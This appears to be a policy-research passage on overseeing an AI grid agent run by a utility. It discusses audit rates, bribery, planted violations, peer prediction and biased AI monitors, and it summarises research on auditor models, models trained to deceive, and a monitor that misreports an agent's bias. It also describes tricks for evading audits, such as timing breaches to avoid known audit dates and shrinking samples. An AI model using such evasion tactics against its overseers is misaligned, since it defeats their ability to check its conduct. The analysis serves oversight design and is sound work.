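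Their model also covers breaches of different sizes. Suppose the terms allow cuts to protected districts only in a declared emergency, and that a false minor emergency is worth 3 to the utility and a false major one is worth 6. With a fine of 15, deterring false declarations requires the overseer to audit more than 20% of minor declarations and more than 40% of major ones. If it audited both at 25%, a false minor declaration would lose the utility 0.75 on average but a false major one would gain it 2.25, so any false declaration would be a major one.

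Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty or a cheaper audit never hurts an overseer who commits in this way. Their result is consistent with Tsebelis's because the police in his model make no commitment. If the fine rises to 30, a committed overseer can cut its audit rate from 21% to 11% and still get full compliance, provided the company can pay the fine.

They also find that an overseer gains nothing by adjusting its audit rates after seeing the overall pattern of reports, under certain conditions, including that each party is too small to affect the pattern. A national regulator with thousands of deployers could meet that condition and publish a fixed table of rates, but a city with one utility does not, because that utility's reports are the whole pattern.

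Commitment can also help an overseer with the wrong goals. If an overseer that cares only about catches commits to an audit rate of 19%, the utility earns 9.15 by breaking the terms, so it does so every quarter. The overseer catches it 19% of the time and makes 0.15 a quarter, whereas it would lose 0.04 if the utility complied. The overseer prefers compliance only if it loses more than about 0.2 from each breach.

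Lin and colleagues find the same tension in a model of a company that must remove people's data from a trained AI model on request. The auditor chooses how many tests to run, and the company chooses how thoroughly to remove the data. The auditor's total payoff is always higher when it announces the number of tests in advance than when it keeps the number secret. But if it values income from fines enough relative to data deletion, it announces fewer tests, and the company deletes less thoroughly. The city should therefore set the audit rate in the terms and leave the overseer to carry out the audits.

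### Making the rate credible

An overseer that has committed to an audit rate always has an incentive to stop auditing, because the utility complies and each audit costs 0.2 without revealing a violation. The utility cannot easily tell whether the overseer has stopped, because even an overseer that keeps to a 21% audit rate has a 39% chance of going a whole year without an audit.

A public random draw would solve this. The terms could state that the overseer audits a quarter if the last two digits of a named lottery result, drawn after the quarter ends, fall between 00 and 20. Nobody can predict the draw while the agent is running, and afterwards everyone knows whether an audit is due, so residents and journalists can see if the overseer skips it. The city could also have the signer withhold the next short licence until the overseer has published any audit that is due. The utility would then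 press the overseer to do the audit, but a lazy or hostile overseer could stop the agent by not publishing.

The draw has to come after the quarter because a utility that knows the audit dates can comply on those dates and no others. Burnat and Davidson (2026) study this problem in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*. In their simulation, a company reports a figure between 0 and 1 in each of twelve rounds, which stand for six years of half-yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. In the rounds it audits, the auditor compares the report with the true figure and flags any gap too large to be chance. Burnat and Davidson test five ways of distorting the reports against five audit policies, running each pairing 30 times.

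A company that always overstates its figure by 5 percentage points fails its first audit under all five policies. A company that knows the audit dates is never caught if it reports honestly in those rounds and overstates in the others. One of the five policies picks its four audit rounds at random, but it publishes them in advance, so it does no better than the rest. When Burnat and Davidson keep the random dates secret, the auditor catches the company in all 30 runs, whether it overstates in every round or tries to guess the dates. The terms should state the audit rate but not the dates.

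Another trick is to report on fewer people. The auditor has to allow for more chance variation when the sample is small. For a true figure near 50%, the margin is about 3 points with a sample of 1,000 and about 10 points with a sample of 100. A company that cuts its sample to 100 can therefore overstate by 5 points without triggering a flag. The auditor catches this only if its policy also rejects samples below 500. A utility could do the same by reporting power cuts from 100 household meters instead of 1,000, so the terms should set a minimum number of meters.

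Burnat and Davidson wrote the reporting strategies themselves. Their simulated companies have no payoffs and do not learn, and the settings are not based on data from real platforms. The benchmark shows which tricks would defeat which audit policies, but not how often companies would try them.

Automatic checks avoid the commitment problem because they cost so little to run that nobody would have a reason to switch them off to save money. Software could compare every switching order from the grid agent with the list of protected districts. The audit rate for that kind of breach would then be 100%, and a fine slightly above 3 would be enough to deter it. However, the software can check only the data it receives, and the utility may control that data. The overseer would still need people to carry out random inspections to check that the meters and logs are accurate.

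### Detection over several audits

So far an audit has found every breach. Darapaneni and colleagues work through a more realistic case, in which a firm has 20 controls (the safeguards it has to maintain), the auditor inspects 8 of them and the auditor spots a fault in an inspected control 80% of the time. One audit finds a given fault with probability 0.8 × 8/20 = 32%. Over *c* audits the probability is

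1 − (1 − 0.32)^*c*,

which gives 69% for three audits.

The higher figure is less reassuring than it looks when a breach continues from quarter to quarter, because the gain also grows. Suppose the overseer audits the utility every quarter in this way, and the utility keeps breaking the terms until the overseer catches it. Over one quarter, the utility gains 3 and expects a fine of 0.32 × 15 = 4.8. Over three quarters, it expects to gain 6.4 and pay 10.3 in fines. The expected fine is 1.6 times the gain in both cases, so auditing for three quarters deters the utility no more than auditing for one.

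Repeated audits help when each one also covers earlier quarters. If an audit covers only the current quarter, the overseer must audit 62.5% of the time to deter the utility with a fine of 15. If the utility has to keep its logs for three quarters, three possible audits could catch a breach, and an audit rate of about 23% is enough. Requiring the utility to keep logs is much cheaper than almost tripling the number of audits. The logs must be hard to alter, and the chip's signed reports could help with that.

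The formula also assumes that each audit has an independent chance of finding the fault. If the auditor's method can never detect a fifth of faults and always detects the rest, three audits find a given fault 63% of the time instead of 69%, and ten find it 80% instead of 98%. Occasionally changing the auditor or the method would catch some of the faults the old method always misses.

The overseer can also choose between shallow and deep audits. Inspecting 8 controls in 62.5% of quarters deters as much as inspecting all 20 in 25% of quarters, and both average 5 controls a quarter. If each visit has a fixed cost, fewer and deeper audits are cheaper. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend inspecting the controls most likely to be faulty and using automated checks to raise the detection rate. A utility that can work out which controls the overseer favors will move its breaches to other controls,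 so some of the sample should stay random.

### An inspection game between two trained models

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the inspection game to training language models. One model, the solver, answers questions, and a second model, the auditor, decides whether to challenge each answer. The solver gets some benefit from a persuasive wrong answer, just as the utility gets 3 from a breach. If the two sides reach a mixed equilibrium, then

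share of good answers = (value of a catch − audit cost) / (value of a catch + cost of a false alarm),

audit rate = benefit of a bad answer / (reward for a good answer − reward for a bad one that the auditor catches).

With the utility's numbers and no loss from false alarms, these formulas give 80% compliance and a 20% audit rate, as before. The penalty appears only in the second formula, so changing it affects the audit rate but not compliance, as Tsebelis found. Compliance depends on the overseer's loss from false alarms. If complaints about auditing an innocent utility lowered the overseer's payoff by a further 0.5, the utility would break the terms 47% of the time instead of 20%.

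Agarwal and colleagues point out that models that adjust gradually will not generally settle at this equilibrium. They therefore change the rewards during training. A controller picks one of eight reward schemes, scores the results on separate problems after both models have trained under it, and uses the score to choose the next scheme.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on programming problems with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. The solver writes a program or declines to answer. The auditor then either writes one test that it predicts the program will fail or lets the program pass. They count any wrong program the solver submits as a "hallucination". At the start, 61.9% of attempts at problems kept out of training were hallucinations. The table gives the final rates.

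| Training method | Wrong programs submitted |
|---|---|
| Changing rewards, solver and auditor | 28.6% |
| Fixed detailed rewards, solver and auditor | 59.8% |
| Fixed right-or-wrong rewards, solver and auditor | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone, same number of training steps | 62.2% |

The 52% reduction that Agarwal and colleagues report is relative to the best of the other three methods. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a separate coding benchmark, the rate was 56.8% with changing rewards and 84% with fixed right-or-wrong rewards, a 32% reduction. Part of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer more often. On LiveCodeBench, the solver trained with changing rewards solved fewer problems than the one trained with fixed rewards and scored worse on the researchers' own measure of value. The researchers ran each method only once, so some of the differences could be due to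 chance.

The experiment gives some support for revising an overseer's rewards and penalties as the other side adapts. The fixed schemes barely changed the solver's behaviour, even though they included an auditor. But a city cannot revise its fines as often as a training process can, and a utility would object to terms that kept changing during an authorisation. The researchers could also check whether each program was correct by running it, but no test can settle whether a power cut was fair.

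A company also responds to penalties differently from a model in training. Training makes behaviour that earned a high reward more likely, and Agarwal and colleagues do not claim that the solver weighs up its chances of being caught. A utility can read the terms in advance, work out the audit rate and comply from the first day without ever paying a fine. It can also act in ways the solver could not, such as altering its logs or lobbying for a smaller fine.

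Small models may be more useful for finding mistakes in draft terms. A city could train one in a simulated grid under the proposed fines and audit rates and see whether it learns to earn more by breaking the terms. If it does, the utility's lawyers could probably find the same loophole. If it does not, the city learns much less, because the model could only try what the simulation allowed.

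## Keeping the overseer honest

A designer can fix the audit rate and use a public draw to show that each audit took place, but neither step ensures that the audit was careful, honest and fair. In the inspection game, the overseer chose only whether to audit. A real inspector can also take money to keep quiet, sit through an audit without checking anything, or favour one side out of habit or sympathy.

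### A bribe and the reward that defeats it

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole modelled bribery by putting a supervisor between a principal, who writes the contract, and an agent, who does the work. The agent knows how productive it is, but the principal does not. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof and sometimes learns nothing. Proof of high productivity would take away the agent's excuse for doing little, so the agent will pay the supervisor to claim that he learned nothing. Tirole assumed that a supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it.

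He showed that the principal can do no better than a contract under which the supervisor and the agent have nothing to gain from a private deal. The principal can pay the supervisor for evidence that the agent would like to suppress, or reduce what the agent loses when the evidence comes out. Either measure leaves the principal worse off than if collusion were impossible, even when nobody takes a bribe.

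In the grid example, the city is the principal, the inspector is the supervisor and the utility is the agent. An inspector who hides proof of a breach that carries the fine of 15 has a 10% chance of exposure, which would cost him 30 in lost career and legal penalties, or 3 on average. He will therefore take any bribe above 3, and the utility will pay up to 15. If they settle on 9, the fine is in effect 9 instead of 15. Deterring the utility then requires an audit rate of at least 3/9, or 33%, instead of 20%. At the committed rate of 21%, the utility earns about 10.1 by breaking the terms and 9 by complying.

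Now suppose the city pays the inspector a reward for each breach he proves.

| | No reward | Reward of 12.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest bribe the inspector accepts | 3 | 15.5 |
| Largest bribe the utility offers | 15 | 15 |
| Do they make a deal? | Yes | No |

The reward has to exceed the fine minus the inspector's expected loss from exposure, so here it must be more than 15 − 3 = 12. The city never pays the reward if the utility complies. Doubling the fine to 30 would let a committed overseer audit less often, but it would also raise the necessary reward to 27, because the utility would be willing to pay a larger bribe to avoid the fine.

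Making bribes awkward to pay is a cheaper defence. If the utility can pay only through a favour worth half as much to the inspector as it costs the utility, such as a consulting job two years later, the necessary reward falls to 4.5. Raising salaries to deter collusion, an idea that Agarwal and colleagues trace to early work in law and economics, is less effective. With a 10% chance of exposure, an inspector's career would have to be worth 150 before the fear of losing it outweighed a bribe of 15.

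This scheme relies on Tirole's assumption that the inspector cannot forge evidence. An inspector who can invent evidence could collect 12.5 for a false accusation, or extort money from an honest utility by threatening to make one. The city should pay the reward only for findings based on records the inspector cannot alter, and only after the utility has had a chance to contest the findings.

### Planting violations

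If the utility always complies, a reward for proven breaches gives the inspector no reason to look. David Rahman addressed this in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). In his leading example, Friday works and Robinson is supposed to watch him. The principal secretly tells Friday to shirk on a few randomly chosen occasions. The principal then pays Robinson according to whether his reports match those instructions, so Robinson cannot earn the reward without watching.

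Suppose a proper audit costs the inspector 0.2 in effort and detects a planted violation 80% of the time. If the city plants one in 5% of audits and pays *R* for finding it, looking is worthwhile when

0.05 × 0.8 × *R* ≥ 0.2, that is, when *R* is at least 5.

In Rahman's model, the principal can plant shirking as rarely as she likes by raising the reward, which is useful when every planted violation means lost work. Planting violations in only 1% of audits would require a reward of 25.

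Planting a violation is easy here, because the city can insert a false switching order into the inspector's copy of the logs without cutting anyone's power. If it did this in half of all audits, a reward of 0.5 would be enough. Airport security services use a similar test, in which software adds fictional weapons to X-ray images to check that screeners are watching. The number of planted orders should vary, because an inspector who knew there was exactly one would stop looking after finding it. The inspector should also have to identify the suspicious order, so that reporting a violation every time is not profitable.

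In Rahman's example, the worker carries out the planted violation. The city should not copy this, because a utility that knew which violations were planted could sell the list to the inspector or explain away a real breach as a planted one.

### Who guards the guardians

Whoever keeps the list for the city could sell it too. Hurwicz discussed this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, published in 2008. The written rules describe the game that the designer wants people to play, but the people who enforce them are playing a larger game, in which they can also take bribes or ignore the rules. A second set of guardians has the same options, so adding layers of supervision does not solve the problem by itself. Hurwicz thought the chain of guardians could end with people who care enough about the rules to enforce them without a reward.

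In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group access to all the information the regulator has, a place in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same power to sue or prosecute as the regulator. In the grid scheme, a tenants' association from the protected districts could fill this role.

A group like this makes bribery more expensive because the utility has to pay off both the association and the inspector. If the association would want at least 5 to stay silent about a breach, the reward needed to keep the inspector honest falls from 12 to 7. But the association's leaders may settle for much less than its members lose. If a donation worth 1 would win over the chair, the reward has to rise to 11. Ayres and Braithwaite propose making the seat contestable, so that a rival group can expose a captured incumbent and replace it.

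A group can also be too eager to find fault. Harmed residents who staked on "halt" share the utility's bond, so an association of them would gain from every finding of harm, whether or not the agent caused it. Someone with no share in the bond should therefore make the ruling, and the association should be able to see the evidence and challenge the ruling.

### Ruling on harm

Attestation covers only what the chip can record, so Chandra and colleagues leave the question of harm to an audit, a court-like process or some other trusted source.

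Suppose a clinic in a protected district loses power for two hours during a storm. The meters record the cut, but not whether a fair plan would have spared the clinic or whether the emergency the utility declared was real. The overseer has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and reasonable people may disagree about that.

The terms can replace some of this judgement with measurement. If they define harm as more than three hours of peak cuts to a protected district in one quarter, the overseer only has to read the meters. This reduces the incentive to bribe an inspector, though the utility may keep cuts just under the limit. Chandra and colleagues also recommend relying on attested facts as far as possible.

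The remaining judgements need a way to correct mistakes. In Chandra and colleagues' model, others have a limited period to challenge a finding. A challenge goes to a slower process that people trust more, and only a finding that survives can trigger forfeiture of the bond. The model leaves out the cost of making a challenge, which affects who makes one. Suppose an appeal costs the utility 1 and would overturn a correct finding 20% of the time and a false one 90% of the time. With a bond of 20 at stake, appealing even a correct finding would gain the utility 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3 on average. If it also had to pay a deposit of 5, which it would lose if the appeal failed, it would lose 1 on average by appealing a correct finding but still gain 16.5 by appealing a false one.

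Residents face the opposite problem. A ruling of "no harm" may cost each of 10,000 households $2,000, and no household will spend a million dollars to contest it. A public-interest group could appeal for them if it had the right to do so and didn't have to pay a deposit. The design also has to allow for delay. If appeals take two quarters, the utility has three bonds on deposit at any time, totaling 60 instead of 20, and its financing cost rises from 0.4 to 1.2 a quarter.

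### What fails without a credible ruling

The decision to authorise the agent depends only on the residents' stakes and the safety ceiling, so the vote could go ahead even if nobody trusted the overseer. The bond would not work without that trust, because it gives the utility a reason to take care only if carelessness makes a harm finding more likely. When rulings were accurate, routine testing cut the chance of a finding from 9% to 5%, and a bond of 12.5 was enough to make testing worthwhile for the utility.

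If the overseer never misses real harm but wrongly finds it in 10% of harmless quarters, it will find harm in 14.5% of quarters for a careful utility and 18.1% for a careless one. The gap shrinks to 3.6 points, so the bond has to be at least 13.9. With that bond, a careful utility earns about 8.0 a quarter instead of 9.4, mostly because it pays for harm it did not do. It joins the scheme only if its chance of having to pay outside the scheme is at least 4%, up from 2.6%. If rulings are random or for sale, the gap disappears, no bond will make the utility test, and harmed residents have no reliable compensation.

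Chandra and colleagues include an optional market in which people trade forecasts of whether the agent will behave acceptably. The market pays out according to the overseer's ruling, so traders predict the ruling. If the agent does harm in 9% of quarters and the overseer admits to a third of those cases, a contract that pays 1 if the overseer finds harm should trade at about 0.03. Residents who took the price as the risk of harm would underestimate that risk by two-thirds.

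### Paying for honest forecasts

The overseer will often need the opinions of engineers, residents or outside reviewers, who may have reasons to distort them. When the truth comes out later, the city can pay each person according to how accurate they were. A payment formula is a **proper scoring rule** if people maximise their expected payment by reporting what they believe.

The quadratic rule pays 1 − (*y* − *o*)², where *y* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An engineer who believes the chance of harm is 9% expects a payment of 0.918 if she reports 9% and 0.910 if she reports zero. The more obvious formula, 1 − |*y* − *o*|, is not proper. Under it, she expects 0.836 if she reports 9% and 0.910 if she reports zero, and she maximizes her expected payment by reporting zero whenever she believes the risk is below 50%.

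The quadratic rule gives only a weak incentive to be precise. Reporting zero instead of 9% costs the engineer 0.008 on average, and a utility that wanted the lower figure could easily pay her more. To make her turn down a bribe of 1, the city would have to multiply the payments by about 125 and pay well over 100 for a single forecast. Scoring rules encourage careful thinking, but the city still needs protection against bribes.

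### When nobody learns the truth

It may never become clear whether a power cut was fair, so there may be no outcome to score reports against. **Peer prediction** instead pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's. Chandra and colleagues would use outcome scoring where the overseer can make a credible ruling and peer prediction where it cannot. For peer prediction, they adopt the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, which Jens Witkowski and David Parkes introduced in 2012 for groups of three or more.

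Each reviewer gives a judgement, "harm" or "no harm", and predicts the share of other reviewers who will say "harm". To score Ana's judgement, the method takes Ben's prediction, moves it up if Ana said "harm" and down if she said "no harm", then checks the adjusted prediction against Carla's judgement. If Ana saw signs of harm, Carla is more likely to have seen them than Ben's prediction suggests, so moving his prediction up makes it more accurate. A second score rewards Ana for how well her own prediction matches Carla's judgement.

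For example, suppose half of all disputed cases are harmful and each reviewer judges a case correctly 80% of the time. If Ana judges a case harmful, the chance that Carla does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The table gives average scores out of 2.

| What the reviewers do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Everyone reports honestly | 1.54 |
| Ana sees harm but denies it, and the others are honest | 1.39 |
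| Everyone says "no harm" and predicts that nobody will say "harm" | 2.00 |

Honesty is Ana's best choice if the other reviewers are honest, a result Witkowski and Parkes proved for people who share the same prior beliefs. But the third row is also an equilibrium, and it pays more. Economists call it uninformative because the reports don't depend on the case. Reviewers could reach it without conspiring, by learning that they earn more when they agree and that "no harm" is the usual answer. A utility that wanted that answer would not have to pay them anything extra.

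Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) proposed a correction for reviewers who judge many cases. It rewards two reviewers for agreeing on the same case and subtracts how often their answers match on different cases. Honest reviewers agree 68% of the time on the same case and 50% across cases, so they score 0.18. Reviewers who always say "no harm" score zero. But reviewers who collude to say "harm" whenever the case number is odd always agree on the same case and match half the time across cases, so they score 0.5. The city can make such schemes risky by mixing in cases with known answers, much like the planted switching orders.

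The reviewers might also be AI models. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, prove that peer scoring can get two or more AI agents to do anything the designer wants, within their capabilities. The result, which they present as a benchmark, requires that the designer know what each type of agent believes about the others, that different types hold different beliefs, and that rewards be free and unlimited. The proof shows that honesty is an equilibrium but not that it is the only one, so the agents might still give uninformative reports.

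Peer scores have some experimental support. Bergemann and colleagues cite Qiu and others (2026), who trained language models to deceive and found that further training based on peer scores recovered most of the lost accuracy. This shows that peer scores can be useful in training, but reviewers whom a utility is trying to influence are a harder test.

### A weak monitor with its own bias

A city may also use a small, trusted AI model to watch the more capable grid agent, but the smaller model may have its own bias. Bergemann and colleagues study how much control to give such a monitor. Their paper is preliminary and uses a deliberately simple model.

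The right action is a number *θ*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It could stand for how much of a district's load to cut. The strong agent sees *θ* but prefers *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. The weak monitor cannot see *θ*. It can see *b*, perhaps by reading the agent's written reasoning, and it prefers *θ* + *w*. The humans want exactly *θ*, and their loss is the square of the error. They choose among three arrangements:

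- **Approval.** The monitor either lets the agent act freely or imposes the fixed action 1/2.
- **Permissions.** The monitor chooses which actions the agent may take.
- **Rewards.** The monitor chooses how much reward the agent gets for each action.

Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1, and the agent's bias is 0.3 with probability *p* and zero otherwise. Under approval, the monitor always approves, because the fixed action would be worse for it. The humans lose 0.3² = 0.09 if the agent is biased and nothing if it is unbiased.

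Under permissions, the monitor uses its control partly to correct the agent and partly to pull the agent toward the monitor's own preference. It stops a biased agent from going above 0.9, which cuts the humans' loss from 0.09 to 0.063. But it also stops an unbiased agent from going below 0.2, which raises the loss from 0 to 0.0027. Under rewards, the monitor can replace the agent's bias with its own. The agent then always chooses *θ* + 0.1, and the loss is 0.01.

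| Monitor controls | Loss if agent is unbiased | Loss if agent's bias is 0.3 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09*p* |
| Permissions | 0.0027 | 0.0633 | 0.0027 + 0.0607*p* |
| Rewards | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Approval is best when *p* is below 1/11 (about 9.1%), permissions are best when it is between 1/11 and 11/91 (about 12.1%), and rewards are best when it is higher. The less the humans trust the agent, the more control they should give the monitor, even though the monitor is biased too.

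The opposite holds for the monitor's bias. With *p* fixed at 5%, under the same formulas, rewards work best when the monitor's bias is below about 0.06, permissions when it is between about 0.06 and 0.08, and approval when it is higher. A city therefore can't tell which arrangement to choose without knowing how biased its monitor is.

### A menu that keeps the monitor honest

Bergemann and colleagues solve this problem by having humans write a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the agent might have. The monitor may only choose from the menu, so in effect it reports the agent's bias. Each schedule lowers the reward for higher actions by just enough to cancel the reported bias, so the agent chooses exactly *θ* if the report is correct.

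Without a further rule, the monitor would misreport the agent's bias. If that bias is 0.3, a monitor with a bias of 0.1 would report 0.2, leaving the agent with the 0.1 that the monitor wants. So each schedule also permits one extreme action far above the normal range and one far below it. The rewards for these actions make the agent choose one whenever its uncancelled bias would push its choice above 1 or below 0, which never happens after a correct report.

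Suppose the extreme actions are 1.8 and −0.8, as in the paper's illustration. If the monitor reports 0.2 instead of 0.3, it gets exactly what it wants when *θ* is below 0.9, but the agent jumps to 1.8 when *θ* is above 0.9. This raises the monitor's average loss from 0.01 to 0.056, so it prefers to report the truth. The humans need to know only an upper limit on the size of the monitor's bias. If that limit is 0.1, the upper extreme action must be greater than about 1.56.

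This works only if the monitor sees the agent's bias exactly and both the monitor and the agent respond to rewards as the theory predicts, which are strong assumptions. If the monitor makes a small, honest error and underestimates the agent's bias by 0.05, the agent takes the extreme action 5% of the time and the humans lose about 0.036. With the same error, they would lose 0.0225 if the monitor could set the rewards freely.

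The monitor must also care what the agent does and be unable to take payment from it. The menu corrects a biased monitor, but a monitor bribed by the utility would need the kind of reward that Tirole described. The agent must also be able to take the extreme actions. On a live grid, this might mean letting it black out a whole district to punish the monitor for a bad report, which no city should accept. The menu is better suited to training the agent in a simulated grid, where the extreme action harms nobody.

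### Who appoints and pays overseers in 2026

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the company has followed its own published safety framework and the law's other requirements for managing catastrophic risk.

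The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's results. The fee rule prevents the developer from paying extra for a clean report, but it also prevents the developer from funding a reward like the one that counters a bribe, so the state would have to fund it.

The rule does not remove the auditor's interest in being rehired. If an audit brings a profit of 1 a year and the auditor's discount factor is 0.9, the business from next year onward is worth 9 today. An unwelcome report that halved the chance of keeping the client would cost the auditor 4.5, even if the developer never offered a bribe.

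Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects their honesty. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally hired their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. A safety framework is harder to check than a plant's emissions, but a city could hire the grid agent's auditors in the same way and charge the cost to the utility.

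Illinois also set few rules on who can be an auditor. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, an opinion column in CPA Practice Advisor, notes that auditors need only demonstrate competence and comply with the ban on financial interests, with no licence, registry or disciplinary board. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private firms would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work.

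The state has limited means of checking the auditors' work. The developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises, and it can redact trade secrets from the copy of the report it sends to the state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that only the attorney general can enforce the law. A developer that violates it, including by failing to have the audit done, faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year.

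California has set rules for AI auditors but no general duty to hire one. Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, along with the voluntary system under SB 813, as CIO Dive reported. According to a bill summary published by CalMatters, auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or business relationship would compromise their independence. A state agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Losing the right to practise would make a bribe more expensive, as the penalty for exposure did in the inspector example. MLex (2026) describes the California laws as a first step toward future audit requirements.

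The federal arrangement, the White House accord of September 2026, is voluntary, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Under the accord, outside auditors assess whether a company's internal safety controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board reviews their reports. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first committee meeting by the end of January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Here too, the company hires the auditor, and its own board members receive the reports and have to act on them.

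California is also considering embedded evaluators, independent verifiers who work inside AI companies. Newsom ordered officials in September to study the idea. An embedded evaluator can see raw logs and talk to engineers, which an annual auditor with restricted access may not be able to do. But daily contact gives the company more chances to win the evaluator over, through friendship or the prospect of a job. If the state adopts the idea, it could pay the evaluators itself, move them between companies every year or two, and occasionally plant a fault to see whether they report it.

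## Making compliance last from one period to the next

Even an honest overseer may have a small budget. If the city can pay for audits in only 10% of quarters, the fine of 15 costs a cheating utility 1.5 on average, while a breach brings in 3. But the utility also makes a profit of 9 in each later quarter that it runs the agent, so the city can threaten not to renew the authorisation.

Chandra and colleagues prove their results for a single governance period. In their model, one period affects the next mainly through whether the agent was already running, which sets the margin it needs, and through its public record, which shapes what residents expect of it. They do not ask whether the prospect of later periods would keep a deployer honest.

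### What the utility stands to lose

Suppose an audit always proves a breach, and the city never renews after one. The utility then loses future profits worth 9*δ* + 9*δ*² + … = 9*δ*/(1 − *δ*) today, where *δ* is the discount factor. In general, it complies when

*g* ≤ *d* × (*Λ* + *δπ*/(1 − *δ*)),

where *g* is the gain from one breach, *d* the chance that the overseer detects and proves it, *Λ* the bond lost and *π* the profit per quarter. If a single breach does not pay under this condition, a series of them does not pay either.

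With a gain of 3, a profit of 9 and a detection chance of 10%, the discount factor must be at least 0.77 if the utility has posted no bond. If the utility also forfeits a bond of 20 when a breach is proven, 0.53 is enough. The fine of 15 works the same way and would lower the threshold to 0.63 without a bond.

Using the bond like this goes beyond Chandra and colleagues' design, in which the deployer forfeits it only after a finding of harm. The terms would have to make proven breaches grounds for forfeiture too, including those that hurt nobody. Such a breach has no victims to compensate, so the city could use the money to lower everyone's bills. The overseer should not keep the money, for the same reason it should not keep fines.

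A larger bond may also tempt the overseer to audit less, unless it has committed to an audit rate. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which harsher punishments reduced inspections, although offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts.

The condition assumes that the utility earns nothing without an authorisation. If it can run the agent outside the scheme, exclusion costs it only the difference between its earnings inside and outside. With a 5% chance each quarter of having to pay the liability of 100, it earns 12 − 5 = 7 outside, so exclusion costs it 2 a quarter instead of 9. It then complies without a bond only if its discount factor is at least 0.94. At a 3% chance, exclusion costs it nothing. Weak courts therefore make it harder both to persuade the utility to join and to keep it compliant.

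### When the agent may not last

A quarterly discount factor of 0.98 corresponds to an interest rate of about 8% a year and easily meets the condition. But next quarter's profit also depends on the agent still being in use. If there is a 25% chance each quarter that the utility retires it, the effective discount factor is 0.98 × 0.75, or about 0.74. This is below the required 0.77, so compliance fails without a bond.

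The table shows how high the chance of detection has to be for agents with different prospects.

| Chance of retirement each quarter | Effective discount factor | Detection needed without a bond | Detection needed with a bond of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.88 | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 0.74 | 12% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 0.49 | 35% | 10.5% |
| 100% | 0 | Impossible | 15% |

The bond hardly matters for an agent that will run for decades, but it provides most of the incentive to comply when an agent will run for only six months.

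Developers replace AI models often, so the city should attach the compliance record to the utility instead of the model. A compute licence has to name a model, but a breach under one model can still count against the utility's application to run the next. The record should also follow the parent company. Otherwise, the utility could set up a new subsidiary for each agent and start with a clean record.

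### The last quarter

Telser argued that an agreement can enforce itself only if the parties are unsure when their dealings will end. If everyone knows which quarter is the last, the utility will cheat in that quarter because it has no future profit to lose. In the standard version of the problem, good behaviour then becomes pointless in the second-to-last quarter too, and so on back to the first.

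The grid agreement does not unravel completely, because exclusion takes away real profits. Suppose the utility announces a retirement date, has posted no bond and discounts at 0.98. In the final quarter, it breaks the terms and earns 12. One quarter earlier, a breach gains 3 but carries a 10% chance of losing that 12, an expected loss of about 1.2. The expected loss is about 2.2 two quarters before the end and 3.1 three quarters before the end, when it first exceeds the gain. The utility therefore complies through that quarter and cheats in the last three.

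With a bond of 20, it would cheat for the last two quarters. A bond slightly above 30 would prevent that, but the city could more cheaply keep the bond of 20 for two quarters after the agent stops. The overseer could audit the final quarter's logs during that time. Three 10% chances of detection combine to 27%, so a breach in the final quarter would cost 5.4 on average.

### An overseer who would rather forgive

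The threat works only if the overseer carries it out. In a one-off game, it sends the warning letter, which costs it 1, instead of ordering the shutdown, which costs it 5. In a repeated game, the utility learns from the letter that the threat is empty and breaks the terms every quarter. If each breach costs the overseer *v*, it prefers the shutdown when

5 − 1 ≤ *δ*ₒ*v*/(1 − *δ*ₒ),

where *δ*ₒ is the overseer's own discount factor. If *v* is 1, this has to be at least 0.8. An official with a 25% chance of leaving the job each quarter has an effective discount factor of about 0.74, so she sends the letter and leaves the consequences to her successor. If she counted the residents' loss of 5 from each breach as her own, 0.44 would be enough.

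The city can make it easier for the overseer to punish a breach. Because the licence expires, she can already shut the agent down by doing nothing. The terms could also require someone else's signature for any renewal after a proven breach, so that she could truthfully tell people who complain that the decision is not hers.

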